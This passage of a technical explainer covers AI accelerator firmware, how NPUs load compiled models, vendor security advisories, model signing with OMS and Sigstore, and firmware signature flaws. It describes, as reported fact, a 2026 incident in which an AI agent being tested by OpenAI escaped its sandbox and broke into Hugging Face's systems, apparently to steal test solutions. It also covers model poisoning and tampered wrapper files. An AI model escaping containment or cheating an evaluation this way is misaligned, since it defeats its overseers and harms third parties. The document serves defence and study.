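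To run the model, an application gives the overlay to the driver. The driver picks enough columns of the grid for it and asks the firmware to create a context, a separate environment for this workload. MERT, a privileged part of the firmware, handles the request and creates ERT, a restricted part that serves the workload. The application copies the ctrlcode into a 64 MB buffer that ERT can read and submits a command through the driver. ERT then executes the ctrlcode, which starts data transfers while the grid does its arithmetic. An interrupt signals to the driver that the work is finished.

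Santan lists 11 steps in this process, from compiling the model to the final interrupt, and none includes a signature check on the overlay or the ctrlcode. A single check by the driver wouldn't be enough to protect the ctrlcode, because the buffer stays mapped into the application's memory and the application could change the commands after the check.

### Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100

According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 (AIC100)*, the card has no flash memory for its firmware. It starts from a small loader in read-only memory, which nobody can rewrite after the chip leaves the factory. The host gives this ROM loader the location of a second loader, which the ROM loader fetches, validates and runs. The second loader sets up the card's memory, gets the runtime firmware from the host, validates it, and starts it on the card's management processor.

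The documentation doesn't define "validates." Qualcomm adapted the process from its phone chips, so a signature check is likely, but the word could also mean a simpler test of the file.

Because the card starts afresh each time, an intruder can't store altered firmware in its flash memory and wait for the next restart. But the host still chooses which files to send, so an attacker who controls the host could send an older release. The documentation doesn't mention a minimum-version check that would make the card reject it.

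A compiled model for this card is an ELF file, the format that Linux uses for ordinary programs. The host asks the management firmware to load the file into the card's memory and then activate it on one or more idle processors (a card has up to 16). The host then sends input data and receives results until it deactivates the workload. The documentation describes no signature check at any of these steps. According to the documentation, the card can also run general computing work, so the hardware doesn't require the file to contain a neural network.

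### Intel's NPU

Intel's driver does more of the loading than AMD's. Its Linux source code checks that the firmware file is well formed before using it. The file must be longer than its header, and the header must have the expected version. The memory addresses in the header must lie in a permitted range, and the address where execution starts must fall inside the firmware image. The driver rejects firmware with an interface older than version 3.0. If the interface is newer but its major version differs from the one the driver expects, the driver prints a warning and continues.

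These tests catch a damaged or mismatched file, but this code contains no signature check, so the tests would miss an attacker's changes to the firmware's instructions if the header stayed the same. After the tests, the driver copies the image into memory and marks one section of it read-only for the NPU.

The hardware may verify the firmware at the next step. In an older source file for one generation of the NPU, Intel's driver writes the firmware's starting address to a register whose name includes "verification address", then sets a bit called "done". The register's name suggests that something in the chip verifies the image, but neither the code nor Intel's security advisories explain what the chip checks, which key it uses or what happens if the check fails. These sources therefore don't establish whether a modified firmware file would run.

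The driver code helps an auditor find the right file. For each generation of the chip, the driver tries two filenames in order, and a comment in the code labels only the second as production firmware. If a file with the first name exists, the driver uses that one. Putting a file there takes administrator rights, but an auditor who hashes only the production file could be examining firmware that the NPU isn't running. The driver logs the name and version of the file it used, but it copies the version text from the file itself, so an attacker who altered the file could leave that text unchanged.

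### Why the firmware is signed and the compiled model isn't

AMD signs its NPU firmware, and Qualcomm's card validates each stage of its firmware. Neither vendor's documentation describes a signature check on the compiled model, although both describe the model's path through the chip step by step. That omission is weak evidence that no check exists. Stronger evidence is that both documents link to open-source compilers that anyone can use to build workloads for these chips, and the output of those compilers wouldn't run if the hardware accepted only vendor-signed workloads.

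It is reasonable for the chip to run compiled models that AMD hasn't signed. Ordinary processors also run programs that the chipmaker never signed, and the operating system limits what each program can do. If AMD had to sign every compiled model, developers couldn't run their own models without its permission, and AMD would have no practical way to judge billions of weights before signing them. The drawback is that the chip can't verify that a compiled model is the one its publisher made, so software on the host has to do this before it gives the workload to the driver.

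When a model is compiled on the user's machine, the output has different bytes from the original, so neither the publisher's signature nor the hashes in the publisher's manifest apply to it. Runtimes often save the compiled version to avoid repeating the work. Someone who replaces the saved copy can change what the NPU runs without touching the signed file.

### What contains a compiled model

Since the NPU will run any workload that a program submits, safety depends on limiting what the workload can reach. AMD's design gives each workload a partition of whole columns of the grid, and hardware registers isolate the partitions from each other. Phoenix chips have five columns and can hold six workloads at a time, while Strix Point chips have eight and can hold 16. Inside the microcontroller, memory protection separates each workload's ERT from the others and from MERT, so the ctrlcode shouldn't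 be able to alter the firmware that manages the chip.

Access to the computer's main memory is the hardest thing to restrict, because a large model can't run without it. A Strix Point NPU has 4 MB of shared memory on the chip, about a thousandth of the size of a 4 GB model, so the weights have to stream in from main memory. AMD protects main memory with a process address space identifier (PASID), a number attached to the NPU's memory requests that determines which process's memory they can reach. For example, a workload submitted by a photo editor can use the photo editor's memory but not the browser's.

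The firmware sets both the column registers and the PASIDs, so this isolation is only as reliable as the firmware. Workloads can take turns on the same columns, and then the firmware has to change the PASID at every switch. In Hou's code, the driver gives the firmware a process's PASID only if PASID support is on, and otherwise sends zero. In that case the identifiers can't separate processes, and isolation depends on whatever other memory protection the driver has set up.

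Qualcomm's card is simpler. Each processor runs one workload at a time, and the management firmware decides which parts of the card's own memory, up to 32 GB, each processor can use. Data moves between host and card through a channel reserved for one workload, and host software specifies the addresses, whereas on AMD's NPU the ctrlcode contains the commands that copy data. A malicious workload on Qualcomm's card therefore seems to have a less direct route to the host's memory, although a flaw in the management firmware could still give it access.

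An application can send that firmware messages that the driver passes on without interpreting, so the firmware has to safely handle anything a hostile program sends. Some messages carry a checksum, which the automotive version of the card requires. Checksums detect accidental damage, but an attacker can compute a new one for a malicious message.

The card can also recover when one user's workload crashes. It notifies the host, and the two clean up only that workload's processors and data channel. The workload loses any inputs it was processing, but other users' work should continue. Qualcomm designed this feature to limit the effects of errors, and it isn't evidence that the card can contain a workload built to break out.

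### What a malicious workload could reach

A malicious workload can harm the application that loaded it even if it is perfectly isolated from other programs. The workload produces the model's output, so it can give wrong answers or insert a harmful command for an agent to run. On AMD's NPU, the PASID protects other programs from the workload, but the workload may still be able to read other data in the memory of the process that loaded it, such as the document a user is editing.

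If the separation between workloads failed, an attacker could read another program's prompts and answers, or copy its weights. On a laptop, both programs usually belong to the same person, but a server card may hold the work of several customers, so the failure could expose one company's data to another.

A failure of the protection around main memory would be worse, because the workload could then read memory belonging to other programs or the operating system, which may contain passwords and encryption keys. If it could also write there, it could change the operating system's code and take control of the host. A compiled model could then do as much damage as a malicious pickle file, or more, since a pickle's code starts with only the user's rights.

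An attacker could also try to escape from ERT into MERT on AMD's microcontroller. MERT creates the contexts for all the other workloads, and the firmware it belongs to assigns their PASIDs, so an attacker who controlled MERT could undo the protections for every program that uses the NPU. Antivirus software would probably miss this attack because it examines files and processes on the host, not what runs inside the accelerator.

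### What the vendors' advisories show

Five security advisories, covering 16 flaws in total, show where parts of this protection have failed. AMD published AMD-SB-7017 (2024), about its NPU driver, and AMD-SB-7037 (2025). Intel published INTEL-SA-01304 (2025), INTEL-SA-01403 (2026) and, three months later, INTEL-SA-01424 (2026).

| Advisory | Date | Flaws | Severity (out of 10) | Fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
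| AMD-SB-7017 | November 2024 | Driver fails to check pointers (3) and a buffer's size (1) | 8.8, 8.8, 8.8; 5.5 | Ryzen AI Software 1.2 |
| AMD-SB-7037 | April 2025 | Integer overflows in the driver (3); wrong permissions on the installation folder (1) | 7.9, 7.9, 7.3; 7.3 | Ryzen AI Software 1.3 |
| INTEL-SA-01304 | November 2025 | Denial of service through the driver (2); leftover data exposed (1) | 6.8, 5.1; 2.0 | Linux 1.16.0, Windows 32.0.100.4023 |
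| INTEL-SA-01403 | February 2026 | Faulty condition checks in the firmware (3) | 6.8, 5.7, 2.0 | Linux 1.24.0, Windows 32.0.100.4297 |
| INTEL-SA-01424 | May 2026 | Faulty condition check in the firmware (1); wrong permissions in the Windows installer (1) | 6.9; 5.4 | Linux 1.26.0, Windows 32.0.100.4511 |

All 16 flaws need local access, so the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. An ordinary user account is enough, and only three of the flaws also require action by another person. A user who loads a malicious pickle file or runs a script from a bad repository gives the attacker this access, and a flaw in the NPU driver may then let the attacker's code gain more rights than that user has.

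AMD's three most severe flaws are of this type. The driver accepted a pointer (a memory address) from a program without checking it properly, which could let the program run code of its choice. AMD scored these flaws as having effects beyond the driver. The integer overflows in AMD's second advisory could let a program write outside the memory set aside for it, though AMD rates the likely damage to other data as lower.

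None of the five advisories describes an attack that needs only a compiled model. To exploit AMD's pointer flaws, an attacker has to pass a bad value to the driver, and doing so normally requires a program on the host as well as a model file. Intel doesn't disclose what input triggers its firmware flaws, so outsiders can't rule out that a malicious workload alone could trigger them.

Four of Intel's eight flaws were in the firmware. A signature check would have accepted the faulty versions because Intel had released them. Three of the four flaws could cause a denial of service, and the fourth, which Intel rates only 2.0, could let a user corrupt some data.

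The leftover-data flaw in INTEL-SA-01304 also has a score of 2.0, but it is the clearest example of an isolation gap. Intel's Windows driver released a resource for reuse without clearing sensitive information from it, so an attacker with local access might read what an earlier user had left there. Any accelerator whose workloads take turns using the same memory has to prevent this.

The two permission flaws matter because wrong permissions on an installation folder can let an ordinary user replace files that a more privileged program later runs. A valid signature on the downloaded package doesn't prevent this, since the replacement happens after installation. Both vendors warned that an attacker could use their flaw to gain higher privileges. Either attack requires another user to take part, but Intel rates its own flaw as harder to exploit.

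AMD's higher scores don't mean that its NPU is less safe than Intel's. AMD used version 3.1 of the scoring system, while the Intel scores in the table use version 4.0. The two versions can give similar scores. Intel rated its most serious flaw from 2025 at 6.8 under version 4.0 and 6.5 under version 3.1. Also, outside researchers reported all eight of AMD's flaws, while Intel's own employees found six of Intel's eight. More flaws may remain in whichever driver fewer people have examined.

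Staying protected takes regular updates. Someone who installed Intel's fixed driver in November 2025 needed another in February 2026 and another in May. INTEL-SA-01304 could confuse even a careful owner, because it lists the fixed versions in a column headed "Affected Versions". Below the table, Intel recommends installing those versions.

Four more Intel flaws became public on 11 August 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20731* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20786* (2026) describe memory errors in the driver, both with a score of 6.9, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-20783* (2026) describes another faulty check in the firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-20908* (2026) describes a race in the Windows driver that gives an attacker time to change something after the driver checks it and before the driver uses it. The Diffusers library had the same type of flaw when it checked one version of a repository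 and loaded another. All four Intel flaws require local access and could cause a denial of service. Their descriptions apply to "all versions" of the driver, and the Lutra Security record for CVE-2026-20731 lists no fixed release, so an owner couldn't tell from that record which driver to install.

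## Signing a model and checking the signature

Accelerators run unsigned compiled models, so any check on who made a model has to happen on the host, before the driver receives it. The host can use an ordinary digital signature for this check, but a model comes as a folder of files, some very large, and signing only a few of them leaves the rest open to tampering.

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for these signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works for models of any type and size, along with a free tool that signs and verifies them.

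### How OMS signs a model

The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and chat template. It uses a hash function such as SHA-256 and writes all the hashes into one manifest.

The tool packages the manifest in a format borrowed from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes the format's three layers. The innermost is a statement in the in-toto format that identifies the signed files and gives their hashes. An envelope around the statement holds the signature, which the tool makes with the publisher's private key. The outermost layer, the bundle, adds whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate.

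With a detached signature, the publisher stores the bundle as a separate file and leaves the model's files unchanged. A publisher can sign a model released years ago this way, and a loader that doesn't support signatures will still load the model. But an attacker, or anyone who copies the model to another site, can leave the bundle out. Checking signatures therefore adds little protection on a machine that also accepts unsigned models.

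To verify a model, the tool hashes the files on disk again and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. It also checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and that the signer is the one the user expects. The model passes only if all three checks succeed.

### An example with three files

Suppose a publisher signs a model made up of config.json, chat_template.jinja and model.safetensors. The manifest lists the template's hash as 41c9... (invented and shortened). The table shows what a verifier finds after various kinds of tampering.

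| What an attacker does after signing | Files compared with the manifest | Signature on the manifest | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three match | Valid | Expected |
| Adds a fourth file, extra.py | Three match, one is not listed | Valid | Expected |
| Changes the template | Template's hash is now 9d52... | Valid | Expected |
| Changes the template and writes 9d52... into the manifest | All three match | Invalid | None established |
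| Does the same, then signs the new manifest with their own key | All three match | Valid | Someone else |

A tool that checked only the listed files would accept a folder with an added file, because every listed file would still match. The verifier therefore has to treat an unlisted file as a failure. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to make sure before verifying that nobody has added, removed or modified any files. An extra file is harmless if no program opens it, but one of the 2026 flaws in the Diffusers library let a Python file run just because it had a particular name.

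IBM's verification command skips a settings file for the version-control program Git and the folder where Git keeps its records. These exclusions are reasonable, but an attacker can change anything in a skipped location without causing the check to fail, so the list of exclusions should be short.

A signature check can fail without an attack. IBM's users have to fetch the weights with Git LFS, an add-on for large files, because Git alone may download only short placeholders, whose hashes won't match. An interrupted download or a program that converts line endings can cause the same failure. Someone who has seen several of these false alarms may start ignoring the warning.

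### Naming the expected signer

In the last row of the table, the files match, the signature is valid, and the attacker's bundle includes the right key for checking it. Only the signer's identity is wrong, so the verifier has to know in advance whose signature to expect.

Anyone can generate a key pair, and anyone with a suitable login can sign through Sigstore. A valid signature from an unknown person therefore shows only that somebody signed these files. The impostor that copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter model in May 2026 could have carried a valid signature from its uploader.

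To check a Sigstore signature, the OMS tool requires two pieces of information about the signer. For Granite, these are the email address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and the web address of IBM's login service. The tool requires the second because another login service might confirm an IBM email address for someone who doesn't work there.

The user also needs to get the expected identity from somewhere other than the download page. An attacker who writes the model's description can include verification instructions that give the attacker's identity as the expected one, and the check will succeed. IBM publishes the identity in its documentation, which is a better source.

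The instructions in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* are weaker in this respect, because users download the company's certificate from NGC, the NVIDIA service that also hosts the models. An intruder who controlled all of NGC could supply an altered model with a new signature and a matching certificate. A customer who had saved the real certificate earlier would notice the change, but a new customer would not.

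### Key pairs, company certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets the publisher choose how to manage keys. The simplest choice is a bare key pair, which the publisher generates once. It works without an internet connection and doesn't depend on any other organization, so it suits a lab that moves models between its own machines. But the key has no name attached and no expiry date. Anyone who steals the private key can sign models until every verifier has replaced the public key, and the publisher has to find a way to tell them all. A self-signed certificate attaches a name to the key, but only the publisher vouches for that name.

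A company can instead run a certificate authority, which issues certificates to the people or systems that sign its models. Verifiers keep the authority's root certificate and accept any signing key it has certified, so the company can replace a signing key without contacting its customers. But if the authority certifies both the release team and a team that makes test builds, a verifier that checks only for the root will accept models from either. Signing keys are also still a target for theft, although the OMS tool can use keys held in a hardware device, where they are harder to copy.

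Sigstore lets publishers sign models without a long-lived signing key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the system that trains the model proves its identity, or its developer's, through a login service. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate tied to that login and valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, which is a public, append-only record. The publisher uploads the model with the certificate and proof of the log entry. Users can check all of this long after the certificate has expired.

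The project recommends this method as the default for all machine-learning work. It overstates the protection when it argues that, with the log in place, a dishonest employee can't pass off a new model as the company's. An insider who can use the release login, or an outsider who has stolen the account, can still get a valid signature. The log makes that signature visible, but the company has to watch for entries under its name and recognize any it didn't intend.

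The log is still an improvement. Someone who steals an ordinary private key can sign an altered model for a single victim without leaving a public trace. With Sigstore, a verifier that requires proof of the log entry will reject a signature that was never logged.

In return, the verifier has to trust the login service, the certificate authority and the log. The public log also shows outsiders who signed something and when. A company that wants to hide its work on unreleased models can run a private copy of Sigstore, but then outsiders can't watch the log. For publicly released models, the public version of Sigstore is probably the best of these options because it is the only one that lets outsiders see what a publisher has signed.

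### What the hub's own hash can't show

Hubs often display a hash for each file. The hash can reveal a damaged download, and an owner who saved it earlier can tell whether the file has since changed. The displayed hash does not protect against an intruder who controls the hub and can replace both the file and its hash. Gan and Ghodsi similarly object that users have no certain way to verify the checksums in Hugging Face's model descriptions.

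A hub could also sign models on behalf of their publishers. Sigstore suggests that hubs might sign unsigned models as they arrive. That signature would show that the hub received a particular file, but not who made it. An intruder inside the hub might also be able to get an altered file signed.

After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had to work out what the intruder had changed. The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from an isolated environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a technical timeline of what followed. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes, covers about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on the test by stealing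 the solutions, which it expected to find on the hub.

The agent's malicious dataset exploited two flaws. One let the agent read files on a Hugging Face machine, including secrets and access tokens, and the other let it run code through a Jinja2 template. From there, the agent reached the company's internal network and the source control system that stores the code for the company's software.

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps it hosts for users). It had also verified that its published software packages and container images were clean, and it was replacing the stolen credentials. The timeline, published on 27 July, added that the agent had accessed five customer datasets that appeared connected to the test. Hugging Face said no other customer-facing models, datasets,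 Spaces or packages were affected.

These findings are reassuring about the models, but the agent's access went beyond five datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of the public accounts, notes that the agent gained access to a small set of source-control repositories, obtained write permissions and opened a stored secret containing 136 keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change to its code and no unauthorized package or container image that had shipped. Another intruder might have used the same access to try to alter models.

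The evidence about the models also comes from the hub. Someone who downloaded an unsigned model that weekend had to either trust Hugging Face's word or compare the model with a copy or hash from before 11 July, when the agent entered Hugging Face's production systems. If the publisher had signed the model elsewhere, they could have checked it without relying on the hub.

### Who signs models, and who checks

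NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes on NGC since March 2025 and describes NGC as the first major hub to offer signing. Signed models have a badge on their pages. One of NVIDIA's examples is a 131 GB version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA published this copy, but a customer has to trust NVIDIA that the files are the ones Meta released.

IBM still labels the signing of Granite models experimental and warns that later versions may break existing uses. Its instructions specify version 1.0.1 of the verification library, but the command they give installs version 1.1.1.

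Sigstore designed its library so that Kaggle, Hugging Face and other hubs could build it in, and proposed that PyTorch and TensorFlow sign a model automatically when a developer saves it. The announcement of version 1.0 didn't name any hub or framework that had adopted these uses. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face. The purchase might help adoption, since NVIDIA already signs its own catalog, but NVIDIA's signature can't show who made the models that other people publish on Hugging Face.

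Common loaders don't appear to check OMS signatures by default, so publishing a signature protects only the users who check it themselves. NVIDIA and IBM ask users to install a separate tool and run a verification command. Gan and Ghodsi wrote in 2025 that existing machine-learning systems lacked any check of authenticity. Arif, Lou and Zheng observe in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) that people who run models locally rarely apply the integrity policies used in industry.

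An organization can enforce the check by having its server's startup script run the verification command and stop if the command fails. An attacker could also offer a fake download of the verification tool, so NVIDIA recommends checking the tool's hash during installation.

### How long the check takes

OpenSSF recommends checking a model's signature each time the model is used, as well as when someone uploads it to a hub or selects it for deployment. Checking the signature itself takes very little time, but the tool also has to read and hash every byte of the model. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 GB, so hashing it at an assumed 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. A 4 GB model on a laptop would take two seconds at the same speed.

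Real speeds can be much lower. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing GPT2-XL, an 8.6 GB model, took up to 26 seconds on a CPU, depending on the hash function. At the slowest speed, about 0.33 GB per second, the 140 GB model would take seven minutes. That delay may be acceptable to a company that starts servers only occasionally, but probably not to one that starts them whenever demand rises.

SHA-256 is hard to speed up for a single file because each step needs the result of the previous one. If the publisher has split the weights into several files, a tool can hash them at the same time, up to the speed of the disk. Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, instead moves the work to the GPU. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and hashes many blocks at once. It then builds a Merkle tree by repeatedly hashing the results in pairs until one hash is left.

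The fastest version of Sentry was 11 to 269 times faster than the main processor. The gain was smallest with SHA-256, because modern processors have special instructions for it, and largest with another function, SHA-3, on GPT2-XL. If the 26-second measurement was also for SHA-3, Sentry reduces that time to about a tenth of a second. For GPT2-XL, the fastest version needed 54 MB of extra GPU memory, while a simpler version, which first copies the weights into one continuous block, needed an extra 8.6 GB.

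Sentry also removes the gap between checking a file on disk and loading it, because it hashes the weights once they are in the GPU's memory. Replacing the file on disk after that does not affect the running model. Gan and Ghodsi want frequent checks partly because insiders can tamper with stored models, and they cite an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's models.

Several limitations make Sentry hard to use widely. Its Merkle-tree hash differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash, so Sentry can't check the file hashes in an existing OMS manifest, and publishers would have to sign the new hash as well. Sentry runs only on NVIDIA GPUs, and Gan and Ghodsi expect specialized accelerators to rely on the main processor for these checks. They tested no model larger than GPT2-XL, so Sentry's speed on a model spread over several GPUs is unknown. Sentry's model check hashes the weights in GPU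 memory but not the chat template or configuration.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe. Mir2k, the account behind two of the malicious GGUF models of November 2026, could have signed both, and they would have passed any check that expected Mir2k's signature. If the account had also signed the files after replacing their templates, the new versions would have passed too. Even a reputable company's signature doesn't rule out a hidden trigger in the weights. A quantized copy has different bytes, so the original signature doesn't apply to it.

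A signature also can't protect files that the publisher left out of the manifest. Arif and colleagues tested an attack through such files on 15 models. They left the models unchanged and altered only two accompanying text files. One was a wrapper, a script that prepares the model's input and formats its answer, and the other was a settings file that the wrapper reads. When the two files matched in a particular way, the wrapper changed the answer after the model had produced it. Checking either file alone was unlikely to reveal the attack, because the hidden condition depended on both.

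The researchers used harmless changes. Adding a banner or a disclaimer worked every time in one set of tests. Changing the order of recommendations worked in only 17% of cases, mainly because many answers had no list to reorder. Shopping assistants produce such lists all the time, so an attacker could expect better results there.

Arif and colleagues then tested several defenses on five of the models. Without any defense, the altered output appeared in 91% to 100% of cases. With partial signing, in which signatures cover items such as the weights and software packages but not the wrapper and settings file, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 82% of cases. This modest drop is poor evidence that partial signing helps, because the signatures don't cover either of the files that carry out the attack. The hidden condition worked every time, and Arif and colleagues attribute the failures to how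 other software formatted, read or filtered the output.

Arif and colleagues write that signing the complete set of files blocks the attack "by construction". This conclusion follows from how a manifest works and doesn't depend on their measurements. If an attacker alters the wrapper or the settings, the altered file no longer matches its signed hash. But the verifier must still check that the signature is the original publisher's, since a malicious developer can sign an altered copy of the whole set under their own name.

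The researchers also propose supplementing signing with TIF-BAH, a check that runs alongside the model. One part compares the wrapper in use with a trusted hash and blocks the wrapper if they differ. The other records which wrapper passed and whether the hidden condition was met, so an auditor can examine the record later.

Unlike an OMS signature, TIF-BAH tolerates changes in spacing, so reformatting a file doesn't trigger a false alarm. This carries some risk in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a condition. A check that ignores indentation could accept an edit that changes what the wrapper does. TIF-BAH also needs a clean copy of the wrapper for comparison, and Arif and colleagues acknowledge that open-source projects don't always have one.

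## When firmware signature checks are missing, broken or out of date

A firmware signature protects an accelerator only if the chip checks it properly and the vendor can withdraw a signed release later found to be flawed. Researchers have found failures of both kinds. None of the public cases involves an NPU, so the examples here come from Arm's Mali GPUs, AMD CPUs and PC boot software.

### Firmware that nobody checks

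Arm designs the Mali GPUs found in many phones and small computers. Like an NPU, a Mali GPU has its own microcontroller, which schedules work and allocates resources. The operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file on disk. In *MOLE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed that the GPU runs this firmware without verifying it.

Researchers altered the firmware so that it wrote a recognizable value to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The value appeared, which meant that the GPU had accepted the altered firmware. The altered firmware could also write to memory inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area meant to keep data secret even from the operating system.

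The TEEs studied keep data encrypted wherever the operating system can access it. The GPU can't compute with encrypted data, so the TEE decrypts it in a protected part of memory. The GPU's microcontroller can access that memory, so malicious firmware running on it can read the decrypted data.

The attacker needs kernel privileges, which give control of the operating system. On an ordinary phone, someone with those privileges can already read almost everything, so the attack adds little. It matters when a company relies on a TEE to hide a model or a customer's data from the operating system. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) reports that MOLE can copy protected data at over 40 MB per second and alter a model's results, with almost no slowdown. At that speed, copying a 4 GB model would take less than two minutes.

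Users can't audit the firmware either, because its source code is closed. Arm supplies it under confidentiality agreements to chip vendors, who pass it on to developers and users. Some vendors post the file on GitHub, and Lu and colleagues warn that an impostor could offer a fake there. Neither the MOLE slides nor Hasan's paper contains a reply from Arm.

According to Lu and colleagues, other GPUs have more protection. NVIDIA's have a separate secure processor that verifies firmware, and AMD doesn't allow modified firmware on its GPU scheduler. MOLE therefore doesn't show that accelerators in general run unsigned firmware. Intel's NPU driver also loads firmware from a file, but it's unclear from the public code whether the hardware then verifies it.

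Adding a firmware check to Mali GPUs is hard because the operating system can't perform it. Lu and colleagues argue that the check has to run inside the TEE. They estimate that the firmware-related code is about 60,000 lines, compared with about 5,000 for an entire small TEE. Including all of it in the TEE would make the trusted code 13 times as long, with more room for mistakes.

Hasan's proposed defense, FAARM, puts the check in the secure monitor, a program that runs at the Arm processor's highest privilege level. The vendor signs the firmware together with a manifest listing its version and hash. The driver passes this package to the monitor, which checks the signature with a public key stored on the device and rejects old versions. The monitor then writes the firmware into the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory, so the operating system can't swap the firmware after the check.

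Over 100 runs, hashing the firmware and checking its signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average. Locking the memory brought the total to 1.56 milliseconds, less than 2% of the time a GPU typically takes to start. But Hasan ran these tests in Google Colab, an online programming service, with software in place of the secure monitor and a text file in place of the protected version counter, so the figures don't measure FAARM's speed on a phone. Its perfect record against simulated attacks shows only that the emulated rules work as written. Still, nobody would notice the delay unless the check were dozens of times slower on real hardware.

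The published procedure also mistakenly requires each firmware version to be higher than the last one accepted. Because the driver reloads the firmware at every startup, the device would accept each release once and refuse it after the next restart. Accepting an equal version as well would fix this.

### A check that accepted forgeries

AMD corrects faults in its processors by issuing signed patches to their microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. The BIOS (the firmware that starts the PC) or the operating system loads these patches at startup, and the processor checks their signatures. In 2024, Google researchers found a flaw, which they called EntrySign, that let them make the processor accept patches AMD had never signed.

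When the processor checks a patch, it hashes the public key it is about to use and compares the result with a stored value to confirm that the key is AMD's. It also hashes the patch's contents, because the signature covers that hash and not the patch itself. Both steps are safe only if nobody can construct a second input with the same hash.

*AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation that the flaw arose because AMD used CMAC, a message authentication code, instead of a secure hash function. CMAC is designed to stop outsiders from forging messages between two parties who share a secret key, but anyone who has the key can calculate a different input that gives the same result. Every processor needs the key to perform the check, so an attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others that share it.

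The key in an old Zen 1 processor was an example from a publication by NIST, the US standards agency, and AMD kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers could easily make new public keys that the processor accepted as AMD's. They also made a patch that could reuse the signature from a genuine patch.

An attacker needs administrator rights to load a malicious patch. MiTAC Computing, a server maker that republishes AMD's security bulletins, says AMD had received no reports of real attacks. The danger is greatest for cloud customers who use AMD's SEV feature to protect their virtual machines from the cloud operator, because the operator has administrator rights. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) uses CVE-2024-36347 for the faulty signature check and CVE-2024-56161 for its effect on SEV, though many accounts call the whole flaw CVE-2024-56161.

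AMD fixed the check by replacing CMAC with a secure hash function. An update to the AMD Secure Processor (another name for the PSP) installs the new check before the main cores can load a tampered patch. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December. The two companies planned to announce the flaw on 3 February 2025, but in January the PC maker ASUS listed the fix on a public download page.

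Delivering the fix has taken much longer. Google's first advisory, reproduced in Openwall (2025), covered Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors, but Ubuntu also lists Zen 5. In April 2026, Ubuntu was still telling administrators that an operating-system update can't fully solve the problem. The computer or motherboard maker has to supply a new BIOS, and the owner has to install it.

The new check has also created a compatibility problem. A computer with an old BIOS can't verify patches in the new signature format, so it can't load AMD's later fixes for unrelated flaws. On an older Linux kernel, trying to load such a patch may return the processor to the outdated microcode in its BIOS. AMD therefore provides a final old-format patch from October 2025 for these machines. Ubuntu won't ship microcode packages newer than July 2025 to any release until the kernel can choose the right patch.

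Linux developers added a partial defense that doesn't need a new BIOS. Since version 6.14, the kernel has loaded only AMD patches whose SHA-256 hashes are on its approved list. This stops malware that relies on the normal loading routine, but an attacker who controls the kernel can bypass the check.

The flaw has helped outside researchers by letting them run their own microcode on unpatched processors. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes tools for doing this and for studying how the chips work. The same security processor also loads AMD's NPU firmware. Nothing public suggests that the NPU's signature check used CMAC, but AMD hasn't published enough about the check for outsiders to rule it out.

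### Signed programs with known flaws

Even a working signature check accepts anything the vendor has signed, including releases that turn out to have flaws. The best-documented example is Secure Boot, the PC feature that checks programs before the operating system starts. The PC's firmware keeps a list called db of the certificates and hashes it accepts, and a list called dbx of those it forbids. A program runs if it matches an entry in db and none in dbx.

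Most PCs come with Microsoft's certificates in db, including one for other companies' programs. A program that Microsoft signed for a single Linux distribution can therefore start on most PCs. *Signed and Dangerous* (Pagani and Vasilenko, 2025) examined about 4,000 firmware images from major PC makers. A typical image accepted about 1,500 signed programs, and some accepted more than 4,000.

A flaw in any one of those programs may be enough to defeat Secure Boot. Pagani and Vasilenko found a signed BIOS-updating tool that an attacker could use to corrupt memory. CERT/CC records that the fix added 14 hashes to dbx. Pagani and Vasilenko also found 30 signed diagnostic consoles that work on hundreds of device models. These consoles are dangerous even without a bug because they include a command for writing directly to memory.

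ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (July 2026) described 11 more such programs. A shim is a small program that Microsoft signs so that it can start a Linux distribution's own boot software. All 11 were version 0.9 or older. An attacker with administrator rights can copy an old shim onto the disk, even if the victim has never used any of the products the shims came from. The shim project had fixed one of the flaws about ten years earlier, but Microsoft hadn't revoked the versions built before the fix.

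Shims older than version 15.3 also don't check whether a boot program meets a minimum version, so an attacker can use one to start a program that a current shim would block. The minimum works only once every signed shim without this check is on the forbidden list.

### Why revocation lags

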